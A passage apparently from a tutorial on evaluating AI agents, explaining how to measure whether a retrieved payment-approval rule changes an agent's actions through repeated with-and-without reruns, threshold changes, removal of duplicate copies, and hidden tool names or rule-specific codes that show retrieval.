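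With a full log, the evaluator can repeat the with-and-without test from the Wi-Fi case many times, using a simulated payment tool so that no money moves. The effect of the record is then:

effect = P(action with the record) − P(action without it)

Suppose the agent asks for a second approver in 18 of 20 reruns with the company's approval rule and in 5 of 20 without it. The rule's effect is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which is large. The evaluator can also change the rule instead of removing it. Suppose the payment is $6,000. If raising the rule's threshold from $5,000 to $7,000 makes the agent stop asking, the agent is responding to what the rule requires, not just to the presence of a document about payments.

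Comparing runs with and without a rule can miss the agent's reliance on it in two cases. If the store holds a second copy of the rule, removing only one may change nothing. If the model has already repeated the rule in its notes, deleting the original from the last step leaves the notes in place. The evaluator therefore has to remove every copy and restart from before the first retrieval, even though the agent may then search differently.

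The bank's hidden tools suggest an easier way to check whether an agent has retrieved an instruction. An agent that calls `get_closure_reason_history_8293` has almost certainly read a document that names that tool. A developer could similarly make the payment tool require a code that appears only in the current approval rule. A payment with the right code would show that the agent had received the rule, but not that it had obeyed it. If the code changed with every new version of the rule, an agent that had found only the old version couldn't pay.
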